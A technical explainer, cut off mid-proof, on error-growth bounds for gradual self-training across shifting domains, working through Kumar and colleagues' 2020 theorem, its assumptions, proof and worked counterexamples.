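# Error-growth bounds for gradual self-training across a chain of shifting domains

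## Background: self-training when the data keep shifting

Gradual self-training is a method for keeping a classifier accurate, without new labelled data, as its inputs drift away from the data it learned from. Such drift is common. Sensors age, road conditions change around a self-driving car, and the neural signals that reach a brain-machine interface can change within a day. Collecting a large labelled set after every change is often impractical, but unlabelled examples keep arriving. The method uses the current classifier to label the new data, trains a new classifier on those labels, and repeats this as the data shift. Each round can introduce labelling mistakes that the next round learns from, and the error bounds in this field give upper limits on how fast those mistakes can accumulate.

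High-school yearbook portraits are one example of shifting data. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015), in *A Century of Portraits*, collected 37,921 front-facing portraits of American students from 1905 to 2013. Over the decades, smiles widen and hairstyles and glasses change, though men wear suits throughout. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a classifier on the 2,000 earliest portraits (1905 to 1935) to tell male from female students. These were the only portraits whose labels it could use. The next 14,000 (1935 to 1969) came without labels, and the goal was to classify the following 2,000 (1969 to 1973) accurately.

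The early classifier correctly labelled 98% of unseen portraits from its own years and 75% of the late ones. Self-training directly on the late portraits raised accuracy on them only to 77%, while self-training through the intermediate years in order raised it to 84%. When Kumar and colleagues instead pooled all the unlabelled portraits for self-training, accuracy was 79% (±3 points), which suggests that the order of the photographs mattered as well as their number.

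### The chain and the algorithm

A domain is a joint distribution over inputs and labels, where each label is −1 or 1. A chain runs from domain 0, the source, to domain T, the target. The source has true labels, and each later domain supplies n unlabelled examples. The best classifier may differ from one domain to the next. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe gradual adaptation as divide and conquer, because it splits one large shift into T smaller ones.

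The algorithm has three steps.

1. Train a classifier h_0 on the labelled examples of domain 0.
2. Go to the next domain, t, and let the previous classifier h_(t−1) assign a label to each of its n unlabelled examples. These are the pseudo-labels.
3. Train h_t on them: from the allowed class of classifiers, choose the one with the lowest average loss on the pseudo-labelled examples. Return to step 2 until h_T is ready for the target.

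Later work keeps this loop. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) adds a weighting scheme to it, and *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) still uses plain class labels as pseudo-labels.

Those plain labels are hard pseudo-labels. The classifier outputs a real-valued score h(x) and predicts the sign of that score. If an example scores 0.2, its hard pseudo-label is 1 and its soft pseudo-label is 0.2, or a probability computed from it. Kumar and colleagues use hard labels. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, write the training step with the classifier's own output as the label, and regard hard labelling as a small change to the loss. The choice matters because a classifier already fits its own scores perfectly. Kumar and colleagues show that with soft labels and the logistic loss, the old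 classifier is always among the minimizers of the loss, so training may never change it.

In the older, standard form of self-training, as Amini, Feofanov and colleagues describe it in *Self-Training* (2022), the true labels stay in the training set in every round. The classifier pseudo-labels only the examples about which it is confident, on the assumption that most of its mistakes lie near the decision boundary. Basic gradual self-training instead pseudo-labels every example and stops using the true labels after step 1, so all later labels come from the classifier itself.

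### Margin, Lipschitz constant and ramp loss

Whether the pseudo-labels in step 2 are correct depends on the examples' margins under the old classifier. An example's margin is how far it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. The classifier outputs only a score h(x), so proofs use the score margin y·h(x), where y is the true label. The score margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong.

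The Lipschitz constant R converts one into the other. A classifier is R-Lipschitz if its score changes by at most R times the distance that the input moves:

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ R·‖x − x′‖.

For a linear classifier h(x) = w·x + b, this holds whenever the length of w is at most R. For example, h(x) = 2x on a line satisfies this condition with R = 2 and has its boundary at 0. A positive example at 0.75 has a score of 1.5. If it moves 0.25 towards the boundary, its score falls by 0.5 to 1.0 and the prediction stays correct. In general, an example with score margin m must move at least m/R before the prediction can flip, so a score margin of 1 guarantees a distance of at least 1/R from the boundary. Without the cap on the length of w, training could make score margins arbitrarily large by scaling up w and b without moving the boundary, so a given score margin would no longer guarantee any particular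 distance.

The ramp loss of an example with score margin m is min(max(1 − m, 0), 1). It is 0 when the score margin is at least 1, 1 when the example is misclassified, and falls in a straight line in between. Suppose five examples have score margins of 2, 1, 0.7, 0.4 and −3. Their ramp losses are 0, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.38, while the error rate is 0.2. The average ramp loss is never below the error rate, so an upper bound on it also bounds the error rate. The more familiar hinge loss has no upper limit. It is 4 for the last example, which raises the average to 0.98, and most of the total comes from that one example. The ramp loss has a Lipschitz constant of K = 1, meaning that it changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in the score.

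If all five examples move by at most 0.25 and R = 2, no score can change by more than 0.5. The examples with score margins of 2, 1 and 0.7 stay correctly classified, the one at 0.4 may become misclassified, and the one at −3 stays wrong. The error was one in five before the shift and is at most two in five after it. A low ramp loss on one domain therefore limits the number of wrong pseudo-labels on the next.

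### Two ways to measure a shift

The argument just given requires a limit on how far *each* example moves, which the Wasserstein-infinity distance, or W-infinity, captures. Wasserstein distances measure how far mass must move to turn one distribution into another, and a transport plan specifies which mass goes where. W-1 is the average distance moved under the plan that makes this average smallest. *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (Auricchio, Loli and Veneroni, 2025) defines W-infinity as the longest distance any mass moves under the plan that makes this maximum smallest.

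If 100 examples are at 0 on a line and one of them moves to 10, W-1 is 10/100 = 0.1 and W-infinity is 10. If all 100 move to 0.1 instead, both distances are 0.1. W-1 is the same for both shifts, but they can affect a classifier differently. If the examples have margins of 0.5, the example that moved to 10 may end up on the wrong side of the boundary, while moving every example by 0.1 cannot cause any error.

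The weakness of W-infinity is its sensitivity to outliers. In the same example, one outlier in a hundred multiplied it by a hundred, though at most 1% of the predictions were at risk. Wang and colleagues object to W-infinity because a few outliers can make it unbounded between distributions that look close and have a small W-1.

Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on handwritten digits that were upright in the source domain and rotated by 55 to 60 degrees in the target. When the digits in the intermediate domains were rotated by steadily increasing angles, accuracy on the target reached 88%. When the intermediate domains were instead mixtures of nearly upright and fully rotated digits, with the share of rotated digits rising by 5 percentage points at each step, accuracy was 33.5%, against 33.0% for self-training directly on the target. Each step in this second chain is small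 in W-1, a twentieth of the distance from upright to rotated, but large in W-infinity, because some images must make the whole rotation at once. A chain can therefore be gradual in W-1 and still give almost no benefit over direct self-training.

Kumar and colleagues measure the shift within each class and take the larger of the two values. If the measure ignored labels, the two classes could swap places without changing the overall distribution of inputs, so the distance would be zero even though every old prediction would be wrong. The per-step shift s is the largest within-class value over the chain. They also assume that the proportion of positive labels stays fixed.

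### A perfect classifier that fails in two steps

These definitions are enough to show why the intermediate domains are needed. Kumar and colleagues construct an example in the plane where each domain has two points, one positive and one negative, each with probability 1/2. The classifiers are linear with R = 1. The source classifier is h_0(x) = x_2, which depends only on the second coordinate.

| Domain | Positive point | Negative point | Score margin of h_0 | Ramp loss | Error |
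|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0% |
| 2 | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) | −1/3 | 1 | 100% |

At each step both points move by 2/3, which is less than the guaranteed margin of 1/R = 1. After one step the source classifier still gets both points right, but by a smaller margin. After two steps the points have moved a total of 4/3, and the classifier gets both wrong.

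Self-training directly on domain 2 does not help. The source classifier gives the point (1, −1/3) the pseudo-label −1 and the point (−1, 1/3) the pseudo-label 1, both wrong. Training then finds a classifier that fits these labels perfectly, for instance h(x) = −x_1, which has a score margin of 1 on each pseudo-label. Its ramp loss is 0 on the pseudo-labels but 1 on the true labels. The unlabelled points cannot reveal the mistake, because two well-separated points are just as easy to classify with the labels exchanged.

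On domain 1, the source classifier's pseudo-labels are both correct. To have zero ramp loss there, the new classifier needs a score margin of at least 1 on (1, 1/3) and (−1, −1/3), and few classifiers with R = 1 have one. One that does is h(x) = x_1, which is correct on all three domains. Another is h(x) = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2, which still uses the second coordinate, but its score on the positive point of domain 2 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which has the correct sign. A short calculation shows that *every* classifier with zero ramp loss on domain 1 gets both points of domain 2 right. The next round therefore starts from correct pseudo-labels, and gradual self-training ends with no error.

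A different source classifier would have avoided the failure in this example. The diagonal classifier h(x) = 0.71x_1 + 0.71x_2 also has zero loss on domain 0, and it would have stayed accurate through both shifts without any adaptation. But Kumar and colleagues say that a simple extension of the example makes the classifier with the largest margin on the source fail too. That seems right, since the points need only keep moving. A good source classifier delays the failure, and the length of the delay depends on the direction of drift, which is unknown at training time.

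### How error passes from one step to the next

The example is clean in a way that real chains are not. Its source classifier makes no mistakes, every domain admits a perfect classifier, and each domain consists of two known points. With real data the first classifier has some error e_0, which becomes wrong pseudo-labels in domain 1, from which the next classifier learns. Amini and colleagues' survey lists this snowballing of pseudo-label mistakes among the main troubles of self-training in general. Most of the theory for chains reduces it to one line:

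e_(t+1) ≤ a·e_t + b.

Here e_t is the error, or the loss, of the classifier h_t on domain t. The growth factor a is the multiple of the old error that a step may pass on. The term b is fresh error, from having only n examples, from the shift itself, or from classes that no allowed classifier separates perfectly. Applying the inequality T times gives

e_T ≤ a^T·e_0 + b·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)),

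and what happens on a long chain depends almost entirely on whether a is above, at or below 1. The table starts each case with an error of 1% and sets b to 1%.

| Step | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 7% | 3% | 1.75% |
| 3 | 15% | 4% | 1.88% |
| 4 | 31% | 5% | 1.94% |
| 5 | 63% | 6% | 1.97% |
| 6 | 127% | 7% | 1.98% |

When a is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. At a = 2 it reaches 127% at the sixth step, which makes it vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Better data help little, since halving both the initial error and b delays this by only one step. The 2020 theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives a bound of this kind, with a growth factor of at least 2.

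With a = 1 the sum is e_0 + b·T, and error grows linearly. The same 1% per step now takes 99 steps to reach 100%, and halving b roughly doubles the chain length that the bound can cover. Wang and colleagues proved a bound of this additive form in 2022. Kumar and colleagues also give a linear bound for a chain with no shift. With unlimited data, a source classifier with ramp loss alpha_0 has a loss of at most (T + 1)·alpha_0 after T rounds.

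When a is below 1, the sum converges, and the bound never rises above the larger of e_0 and b/(1 − a), however long the chain. In the table, b/(1 − a) is 2%. If a chain starts above that value, the bound falls toward it, for example from 10% to 6%, then 4%, then 3%. For a chain to improve this way, the new classifier must contradict enough of the wrong pseudo-labels it learned from to outweigh the errors the shift adds. Neither a margin nor a small shift is enough reason to expect that.

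## The 2020 bound: error can multiply at every step

Wang and colleagues credit Kumar and colleagues' 2020 paper with the first theoretical guarantee for gradual adaptation. The paper's Theorem 3.2 bounds the loss after one round of self-training, and its Corollary 3.3 applies the theorem T times in a row. In both, the growth factor is 2/(1 − sR), where s is the largest per-step shift and R is the Lipschitz constant of the classifiers.

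Kumar and colleagues first proved the result for linear classifiers, and the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning covers any class of R-Lipschitz classifiers. The argument hardly changes, because the linear proof uses linearity to show that moving an input by a distance d changes its score by at most R·d, and this holds by definition for a Lipschitz class.

### The assumptions and what they are for

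The theorem rests on five assumptions. The first is that every classifier in the allowed class is R-Lipschitz, with the same R throughout the chain, so a limit on how far examples move also limits how much their scores change.

Each domain must also have some classifier in the class with a ramp loss of at most alpha*. If a domain had no good classifier, even perfect labels would not help there. The classifier can be unknown and can differ from one domain to the next, so the relation between inputs and labels may change along the chain. The common assumption of covariate shift rules this out, since it allows only the distribution of inputs to change.

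The third assumption is that s is smaller than 1/R, so that an example with a score margin of 1 stays on the correct side after the shift.

R links these three assumptions. For alpha* to be 0, some classifier must score every positive example at least 1 and every negative example at most −1. Those scores differ by at least 2, so the two classes must be at least 2/R apart. The condition s < 1/R then means that every example must move less than half the gap between the classes. If the gap is 0.2, for example, R must be at least 10, so s must be below 0.1. A larger R lets the classifiers separate classes that are closer together, but it lowers the limit on the shift.

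The fourth assumption is that the proportion of positive examples stays the same. Suppose negatives make up 2% of the old domain and the classifier gets all of them wrong but every positive right, so its error is 2%. If negatives make up half of the new domain, the error rises to 50%, even though neither class has shifted and a distance measured within each class is zero.

The last assumption, needed only for finite samples, limits the Rademacher complexity of the class of classifiers, which measures how well they can match random labels. It is computed by giving each of n examples a random sign, finding the classifier whose scores agree best with those signs, and averaging that agreement over many draws. A class that fits noise well can also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Kumar and colleagues assume that this complexity is at most B/√n in every domain, for some constant B. Linear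 classifiers satisfy this with B = R if the inputs have length at most 1.

### Theorem 3.2

Let h be the old classifier and L its average ramp loss on the old domain. It pseudo-labels n fresh examples from the new domain, and training on them produces h′. Then, with probability at least 1 − delta over the draw of the n examples, the loss L′ of h′ on the new domain, measured against the *true* labels, satisfies

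L′ ≤ 2/(1 − sR) · L + alpha* + u, where u = (4B + √(2·log(2/delta)))/√n.

The term u is the sampling error. For B = 1, delta = 0.05 and n = 10,000 examples per domain, it is 6.7%. Reducing it to 0.67% takes a million examples per domain.

For example, if L = 2%, sR = 0.5 and alpha* = 1%, with unlimited data so that u = 0, the growth factor is 2/0.5 = 4. The theorem then gives L′ ≤ 4 × 2% + 1% = 9%.

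### The proof

The first step is to count the examples in the old domain that the shift could push across the boundary. A move of at most s changes a score by at most sR, so only examples with a score margin of sR or less are at risk. (Those that h already gets wrong are among them.) Each has a ramp loss of at least 1 − sR. If they make up a share p of the domain, they contribute at least p·(1 − sR) to the average loss, and no other example contributes less than 0. Hence

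L ≥ p·(1 − sR), or p ≤ L/(1 − sR).

This is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. In the example, at most 2%/0.5 = 4% of the old domain is at risk.

Now let the distribution shift. Because the distance is W-infinity within each class, there is a map that carries every old positive example to a new positive example at most s away, and another that does the same for the negatives. (A map that achieves the distance exactly may not exist, so the proof allows moves slightly longer than s and lets the excess shrink to zero.) If h gets a new example wrong, its score margin there is at most 0, so at its old position the margin was at most sR. Every wrong pseudo-label thus comes from an example that was already at risk. Since the class proportions have not changed, the share q of wrong pseudo-labels satisfies

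q ≤ p ≤ L/(1 − sR).

In the first version of their paper, Kumar and colleagues state this lemma with 2/(1 − sR), but their proof gives 1/(1 − sR). The theorem follows from the smaller constant. With the larger one, the final growth factor would be 4/(1 − sR).

Training on partly wrong labels still gives a decent new classifier. The proof starts with the classifier h*, which has a ramp loss of at most alpha* on the new domain's true labels. The pseudo-labels differ from the true labels on a share q of the examples, and on each of those the ramp loss can rise by at most 1. The loss of h* on the pseudo-labels is therefore at most alpha* + q, or 5% in the example.

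Training minimizes loss on the pseudo-labels. With unlimited data, the resulting classifier h′ does at least as well on them as h*, so the loss of h′ on the pseudo-labels is also at most alpha* + q.

Training on n examples adds sampling error. *Linear Hypothesis Classes* (Dekel and Huang, 2011) gives the standard result for a loss between 0 and c. With high probability, for every classifier in the class at once, the gap between the average loss on a sample and the average on the whole distribution is at most a complexity term plus a term proportional to c/√n. The proof compares the trained classifier with the best one, so the gap counts twice. For the ramp loss, c is 1, and because this loss is 1-Lipschitz, its complexity is no greater than that of the scores. Adding up the terms gives u, and the loss of h′ on the pseudo-labels is at most alpha* + q + u.

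The examples must be new to h. If h had already trained on them, its pseudo-labels would depend on that particular sample, and the standard result would not apply in this form.

It remains to go back from pseudo-labels to true labels. They still differ on a share q of the examples, so the loss of h′ can rise by q once more:

L′ ≤ alpha* + 2q + u ≤ 2/(1 − sR) · L + alpha* + u.

In the example this is 1% + 4% + 4% = 9%, as before.

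The wrong pseudo-labels count twice because the new classifier can add its own mistakes to the old ones. Suppose that 4 of 100 pseudo-labels are wrong and that some classifier gets all 100 true labels right with a score margin of at least 1. That perfect classifier has a total loss of 4 on the pseudo-labels. Another classifier might agree with all 4 wrong labels and contradict only 3 correct ones, for a total loss of 3. Training would then select the second classifier, which makes 7 true errors in 100, the 4 old mistakes plus 3 new ones. A classifier that contradicts more than 4 correct labels would have a higher loss than the perfect one, so training wouldn't select it, and the total number of true errors can't exceed 8.

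The proof needs the ramp loss, hard labels and a limit on the classifier's norm. It needs the ramp loss because one wrong label can add at most 1 to it. It needs hard labels because training on soft ones may leave the old classifier unchanged. Without the norm limit, training could scale up the old classifier's scores until they perfectly fit the labels that classifier produced.

The theorem does not directly cover the classifiers that people usually train, because it is about the classifier that minimizes the average ramp loss on the pseudo-labels. That minimizer is hard to find, since the ramp loss is not convex even for linear classifiers. Kumar and colleagues say that they analyse only the statistical side of the problem, and that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to optimize. Wang and colleagues say that the ramp loss is rarely used for binary classification,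 and their own experiments train neural networks with the cross-entropy loss.

### From one step to T steps

Write beta for 2/(1 − sR) and L_t for the ramp loss of h_t on domain t. Theorem 3.2 then gives

L_(t+1) ≤ beta·L_t + alpha* + u,

which is the recursion e_(t+1) ≤ a·e_t + b with a = beta and b = alpha* + u. All T inequalities have to hold together, so the proof allows each a failure probability of delta/T. This replaces log(2/delta) by log(2T/delta) in u. The effect is small: in the case above with 10,000 examples, a chain of ten steps raises u from 6.7% to 7.5%.

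Applying the inequality T times gives

L_T ≤ beta^T·alpha_0 + (alpha* + u)·(1 + beta + … + beta^(T−1)).

The sampling error from domain 1 becomes part of the loss of h_1, and each of the T − 1 later steps multiplies it by beta. The sampling error from the target enters at the last step, so no later step multiplies it. The table shows a chain of four steps with beta = 4, alpha* = 0, and a starting loss and sampling error of 0.1% each.

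| Where the error arises | Size | Multiplied by | Contribution to the bound at domain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source classifier | 0.1% | 256 | 25.6% |
| Sample from domain 1 | 0.1% | 64 | 6.4% |
| Sample from domain 2 | 0.1% | 16 | 1.6% |
| Sample from domain 3 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Sample from domain 4 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Total | | | 34.1% |

The source classifier contributes three quarters of the total, and the first unlabelled sample contributes most of the rest. If the domains shared a fixed number of unlabelled examples, minimizing this bound would mean allocating more of them to the early domains.

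Corollary 3.3 puts the same result in a tidier form. Because beta is at least 2, the sum 1 + beta + … + beta^(T−1) is less than beta^T. Kumar and colleagues also assume that alpha_0 is at least alpha*, which lets alpha_0 stand in for alpha*. The bound is then at most 2·beta^T·alpha_0 + beta^T·u, and replacing the 2 by beta gives

L_T ≤ beta^(T+1)·(alpha_0 + u).

The simpler form is noticeably weaker than the sum it came from. For the chain in the table, it gives 4^5 × 0.2% = 205%, which is vacuous, while the sum gives 34.1%. The sum is better for bounding the error on a particular chain.

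Both forms require a lot of data. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, and each extra step multiplies the earlier sampling errors by beta. To keep their contribution constant when the chain grows by one step, n has to grow by a factor of about beta², which is at least 4 and reaches 16 at sR = 0.5.

According to He and colleagues, the bound is pessimistic and unrealistic in practice, and becomes vacuous when T is only moderately large. Kumar and colleagues present it as the first non-vacuous bound for self-training under gradual shift. Both descriptions are fair. The bound is informative when the starting loss is tiny and the chain is short, and in the same setting the unadapted classifier can go from zero error to 100% error in two steps.

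### Why the growth factor cannot fall below 2

The growth factor, beta, is the product of 2 and 1/(1 − sR). The second factor comes from the shift and approaches 1 as the steps become small. The 2 comes from switching from true labels to pseudo-labels and back, and it does not depend on the shift. So beta is 2 when s is 0 and larger for every other s.

The upper bound on the new loss in Theorem 3.2 is always at least twice the old loss, so the theorem can't show that self-training reduces error. *ADAPT: A Pseudo-labeling Approach to Combat Concept Drift in Malware Detection* (*ADAPT*, 2025) nevertheless cites it as showing that under gradual shift "self-training can iteratively reduce error". Self-training may well reduce error on malware data, but the evidence would have to come from experiments or a different theorem.

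The 2 also has an odd effect on the choice of step size. Suppose the data drift a total distance of 1.8/R in a straight line, and unlabelled data can be collected at any number of evenly spaced points along the way. A single step is too large for the theorem, since sR would be 1.8. The table shows how beta^T, the factor that multiplies the starting loss, changes as the steps get smaller.

| Steps T | sR per step | Factor from the shift, 1/(1 − sR)^T | Factor from relabelling, 2^T | beta^T |
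|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 8 | 125 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 10.9 | 16 | 175 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 8.5 | 64 | 544 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 262,144 | 1.7 million |

Finer steps reduce the factor from the shift toward a limit of e^1.8, or about 6, but each added step doubles the other factor. After the first few steps, dividing the same path more finely therefore increases the bound without limit.

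The exception is a chain whose steps are close to the largest size allowed. Halving every step replaces each factor 2/(1 − sR) with two factors of 2/(1 − sR/2), which lowers the product only when sR is above about 0.83. In the table, going from two steps to four lowers the bound, while going from three to six raises it. The bound grows most slowly when sR ≈ 0.63, but even then it grows by a factor of more than 14 for each 1/R of drift.

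Wang and colleagues take the exponential growth to indicate that more intermediate domains would worsen performance, and point out that experiments have found a relatively large T to be beneficial. A rising upper bound weakens the guarantee but does not imply that the error itself rises. The conflict with experiments still counts against the bound as a guide to practice, because choosing the number of domains to minimize it would mean taking steps that each use up almost two thirds of the guaranteed margin.

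A sharper proof could not remove the factor of 2 from a single-step bound that uses only the old loss, since Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which one round nearly doubles the loss without any shift. Whether the bound for a whole chain can be improved is less clear. Without shift, their separate argument gives linear growth, whereas applying Theorem 3.2 repeatedly gives at least 2^T. The recursion carries only the loss from each step to the next, so it has to allow for the worst possible arrangement of examples every time, even though an arrangement that permits a doubling in one round may not permit another in the next. A better bound for the chain would have to track something besides the loss or assume more about the data.

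### When the bound stays at zero

Suppose the starting loss is 0, the unlabelled data are unlimited, and alpha* is 0, meaning that some allowed classifier separates the classes in each domain with score margins of at least 1. Every term in the recursion is then 0, so the bound stays at 0 for any number of steps, regardless of the growth factor. The total drift can be arbitrarily large, provided that each step is shorter than 1/R.

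At the start of a step, every example is at least 1/R from the boundary. The shift reduces that distance, but never to zero, so all the pseudo-labels are correct. Training on them finds a classifier with zero ramp loss, which restores the distance to at least 1/R before the next shift. In the earlier example with two points per domain, s is 2/3 and R is 1, so beta is 6. Gradual self-training still ends with no error there, because beta multiplies a loss of 0.

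This is the 2020 theory's strongest result for long chains, and it explains why retraining at every step can beat a fixed classifier by so much. Gradual self-training gets a new margin at each step, while a fixed classifier has only one margin to absorb the whole drift.

In practice, the bound is not zero, because real samples are finite, which makes u positive, and most real classes overlap a little, which makes alpha* positive too. If alpha* is 1%, the initial classifier is the best possible, the data are unlimited and the shift is almost zero, the bound follows the a = 2 column of the earlier table and passes 100% at the sixth step. Smaller shifts would not slow the increase, because the growth factor is already as low as the theorem permits. Kumar and colleagues also give an example of a chain on which the actual loss grows exponentially.

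## Does error really grow exponentially? The 2020 examples

Example 3.4 of Kumar and colleagues is the chain on which the loss does grow exponentially. The error of gradual self-training roughly doubles every two steps until the classifier gets half of all examples wrong. The chain meets every assumption of Theorem 3.2, with unlimited unlabelled data and alpha* equal to 0.

### A chain on which the error doubles

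The inputs are points on a line, R is 1, and the classifiers have the form h(x) = wx + b with w between −1 and 1. Half of all examples are negative and stay at −10 in every domain. In the source domain, 1% of all examples are positives at −0.98 and 49% are positives at 1. The starting classifier, h_0(x) = x, misclassifies the positives at −0.98 and gets everything else right with a score margin of at least 1, so alpha_0 is 0.01.

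The positives at 1 then cross the boundary in batches. Each batch takes two moves, first to 0.01, which is still on the correct side, and then to −0.98. The first six batches are 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16% of all examples, and the last is the remaining 17.5%.

In domain 1, the first batch is at 0.01. The classifier labels it positive, which is correct, and labels the old 1% at −0.98 negative, which is wrong. Training on these pseudo-labels has two serious candidates:

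- The old classifier, h(x) = x, agrees with every pseudo-label. Its ramp loss is 0.02 on each point at −0.98 and 0.99 on each point at 0.01, so its average loss is 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.00515.
- The classifier h(x) = x + 5 is correct on every true label. It contradicts the wrong pseudo-labels on 1% of the examples and has no loss on the others, so its average loss is 0.01.

Training leaves the classifier unchanged. In domain 2, the batch moves to −0.98, the classifier labels it negative, and the error rises to 1.5%.

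A group of wrong pseudo-labels can hold the boundary in place only against a new batch of roughly its own size or smaller. If 2% of the examples had moved to 0.01 at once, the old classifier's loss would have been 0.02, training would have switched to a correct classifier, and the error would have dropped to zero. Once a small enough batch has crossed, the group is larger and can hold the boundary against a larger batch.

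| Domain | Share of examples that crossed in the last two steps | Error | Growth over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1% | – |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1% | 2.5% | 1.67 |
| 6 | 2% | 4.5% | 1.80 |
| 8 | 4% | 8.5% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 8% | 16.5% | 1.94 |
| 12 | 16% | 32.5% | 1.97 |
| 14 | 17.5% | 50% | 1.54 |

The classifier does not change until domain 12, when about two thirds of the positives have crossed. The points at −0.98 then outnumber the positives still at 1, and training moves the boundary 0.02 to the right, in the wrong direction. The last batch lands at 0.01, on the wrong side of the boundary. From then on, every pseudo-label is negative and the classifier gets every positive wrong.

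The positions in this account differ from the published ones. Kumar and colleagues put the two stops at 0.5 and −0.1 and say that the classifier stays at h(x) = x. But with those stops its loss on the pseudo-labels of domain 1 is 0.0115, against 0.0100 for h(x) = x + 5, so exact training would correct the mistake at the first step. Moving the stops to 0.01 and −0.98 repairs the example and leaves the errors in the table as they were. (The published version also keeps the waiting batches a tiny distance apart, so that a map can send each of them to a different place.)

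The classifier h(x) = x + 5, or (w, b) = (1, 5), labels every example in every domain correctly, with a score margin above 1, so the correct labelling rule never changes along the chain. The unadapted classifier makes exactly the errors in the table, so they come from the drift rather than from self-training. The wrong pseudo-labels stop self-training from correcting them.

The example also starts with an unlucky classifier. With enough labelled source data, training would find a classifier with zero loss, such as h(x) = x + 5. It could return h_0(x) = x only if the labelled sample missed the 1% of positives at −0.98, which happens 37% of the time with 100 labelled examples and almost never with 1,000. Even then, every boundary from −9 to 0 fits the sample equally well, and h_0 puts its boundary at the far right of that range. A boundary midway between the two classes would have stayed correct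 for the whole chain. The theorem assumes only that the starting loss is small, so it has to cover this start too.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Kumar and colleagues call their analysis tight. For any alpha_0 up to 1/4, their example gives a loss after 2T steps of at least

min(0.5, ½·2^T·alpha_0).

So no bound of the form alpha_0 times a polynomial in T can hold for gradual self-training under the 2020 assumptions alone. The algorithm's error grows exponentially in the worst case, and a better proof could not remove the exponential factor.

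The error in the example grows much more slowly than the theorem allows. It doubles every two steps, which is a factor of about 1.41 per step. With the published stops, the largest move is s = 0.6, so the theorem allows a factor of 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 per step. From a starting loss of 1%, that bound passes 100% at the third step, while the error in the example takes more than a dozen steps to reach 50%. With the repaired stops, s is 0.99 and the theorem's factor is 200, so the gap is far wider.

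The error can still grow exponentially when s really is 0.6, though more slowly. In one example, the stops are at 0.4 and −0.2, the misclassified 1% starts at −0.2, and each batch is 30% of the examples that are already wrong. In domain 1, the old classifier's loss on the pseudo-labels is 0.8 × 1% + 0.6 × 0.3% = 0.98%, just below the 1% of a correct classifier, so the boundary stays where it is. The old classifier's loss remains lower at each later batch until about half the positives have crossed. The error grows by a factor of 1.3 every two steps, or 1.14 per step. The worst possible growth factor at s = 0.6 is therefore between 1.14 and 5 per step, a wide range given that the factor compounds over a long chain.

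The example also leaves open whether growth depends on the number of steps or on the distance travelled. Each doubling in the table requires a batch to travel almost 2/R, in two moves that are nearly as long as the theorem permits. Nothing in the example suggests that cutting the same path into a thousand tiny steps would make the actual error double at each one, as the theorem's bound does. (Averaged over all examples, the path is only about 1 long, which will matter for the additive bound.)

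### With the hinge loss, two steps are enough

The doubling is slow because the ramp loss caps the influence of each wrong pseudo-label at 1. The hinge loss has no cap, which Kumar and colleagues use in Example 3.7 to build a chain that fails after two steps.

The example is in the plane, again with R = 1. For a starting error of 1%, the bulk of the data (99%) consists of positives at (1, 1) and negatives at (−1, −1). The other 1% consists of outliers, with positives at (−½, 99) and negatives at (½, −99). The starting classifier uses only the first coordinate, h_0(x) = x_1, so it misclassifies only the outliers. Its hinge loss is 1.5%. A classifier that used only the second coordinate would classify every point correctly.

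The first coordinate of the bulk then shrinks from 1 to 1/3 in domain 1 and becomes −1/3 in domain 2, with the signs reversed for the negatives. The outliers stay where they are. In domain 1 all the pseudo-labels on the bulk are correct, and giving some weight to the second coordinate would improve the score margins there but increase the loss on the outliers, whose pseudo-labels are wrong. There are 99 times fewer outliers, but their second coordinate is 99 times larger, so the two effects cancel exactly and the best classifier for the hinge loss is still x_1. In domain 2 the bulk has crossed the boundary, and the error goes from 1% to 100%.

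With the ramp loss, the 1% of wrong labels could not have kept the boundary in place when the other 99% were correct. The example matters for practice because cross-entropy, a common loss for training neural networks, also has no upper limit. It does not show that such networks fail this way, since it needs outliers at a carefully chosen distance.

### Without drift, the loss grows at most linearly

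In Example 3.4, the drift keeps bringing new points up to the boundary. This stops if the data do not change, and Proposition 3.8 of Kumar and colleagues gives a linear bound for that case. With unlimited unlabelled data, the loss after T rounds is at most alpha_0·(T + 1), where alpha_0 is the initial loss. An initial loss of 1% can therefore grow to at most 11% after ten rounds.

Besides the loss L, the proof tracks the unlabelled loss U, which is the average ramp loss a classifier would have if all its predictions were correct. Only examples with scores between −1 and 1 contribute to U, so it measures how much of the data lies near the boundary. Computing it requires no true labels.

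1. U is never larger than L. Treating a prediction as correct can only raise an example's score margin, and a higher score margin never increases the ramp loss. At the start, then, U is at most alpha_0.
2. Self-training never increases U. The old classifier's loss on its own pseudo-labels is exactly its U. Training finds a classifier whose loss on those pseudo-labels is no higher, and by the first step, applied with pseudo-labels in place of true labels, the new classifier's U is no higher than that loss. So U stays at or below alpha_0 in every round.
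3. One round adds at most U to the loss. If the old classifier gets an example right, the pseudo-label equals the true label, so the new classifier's loss on the two is the same. If the old classifier gets it wrong, its own loss there is already 1, the most that the new classifier can have. Averaging over all examples, the new loss on the true labels is at most the new loss on the pseudo-labels plus the old loss, and the first of these is at most U.

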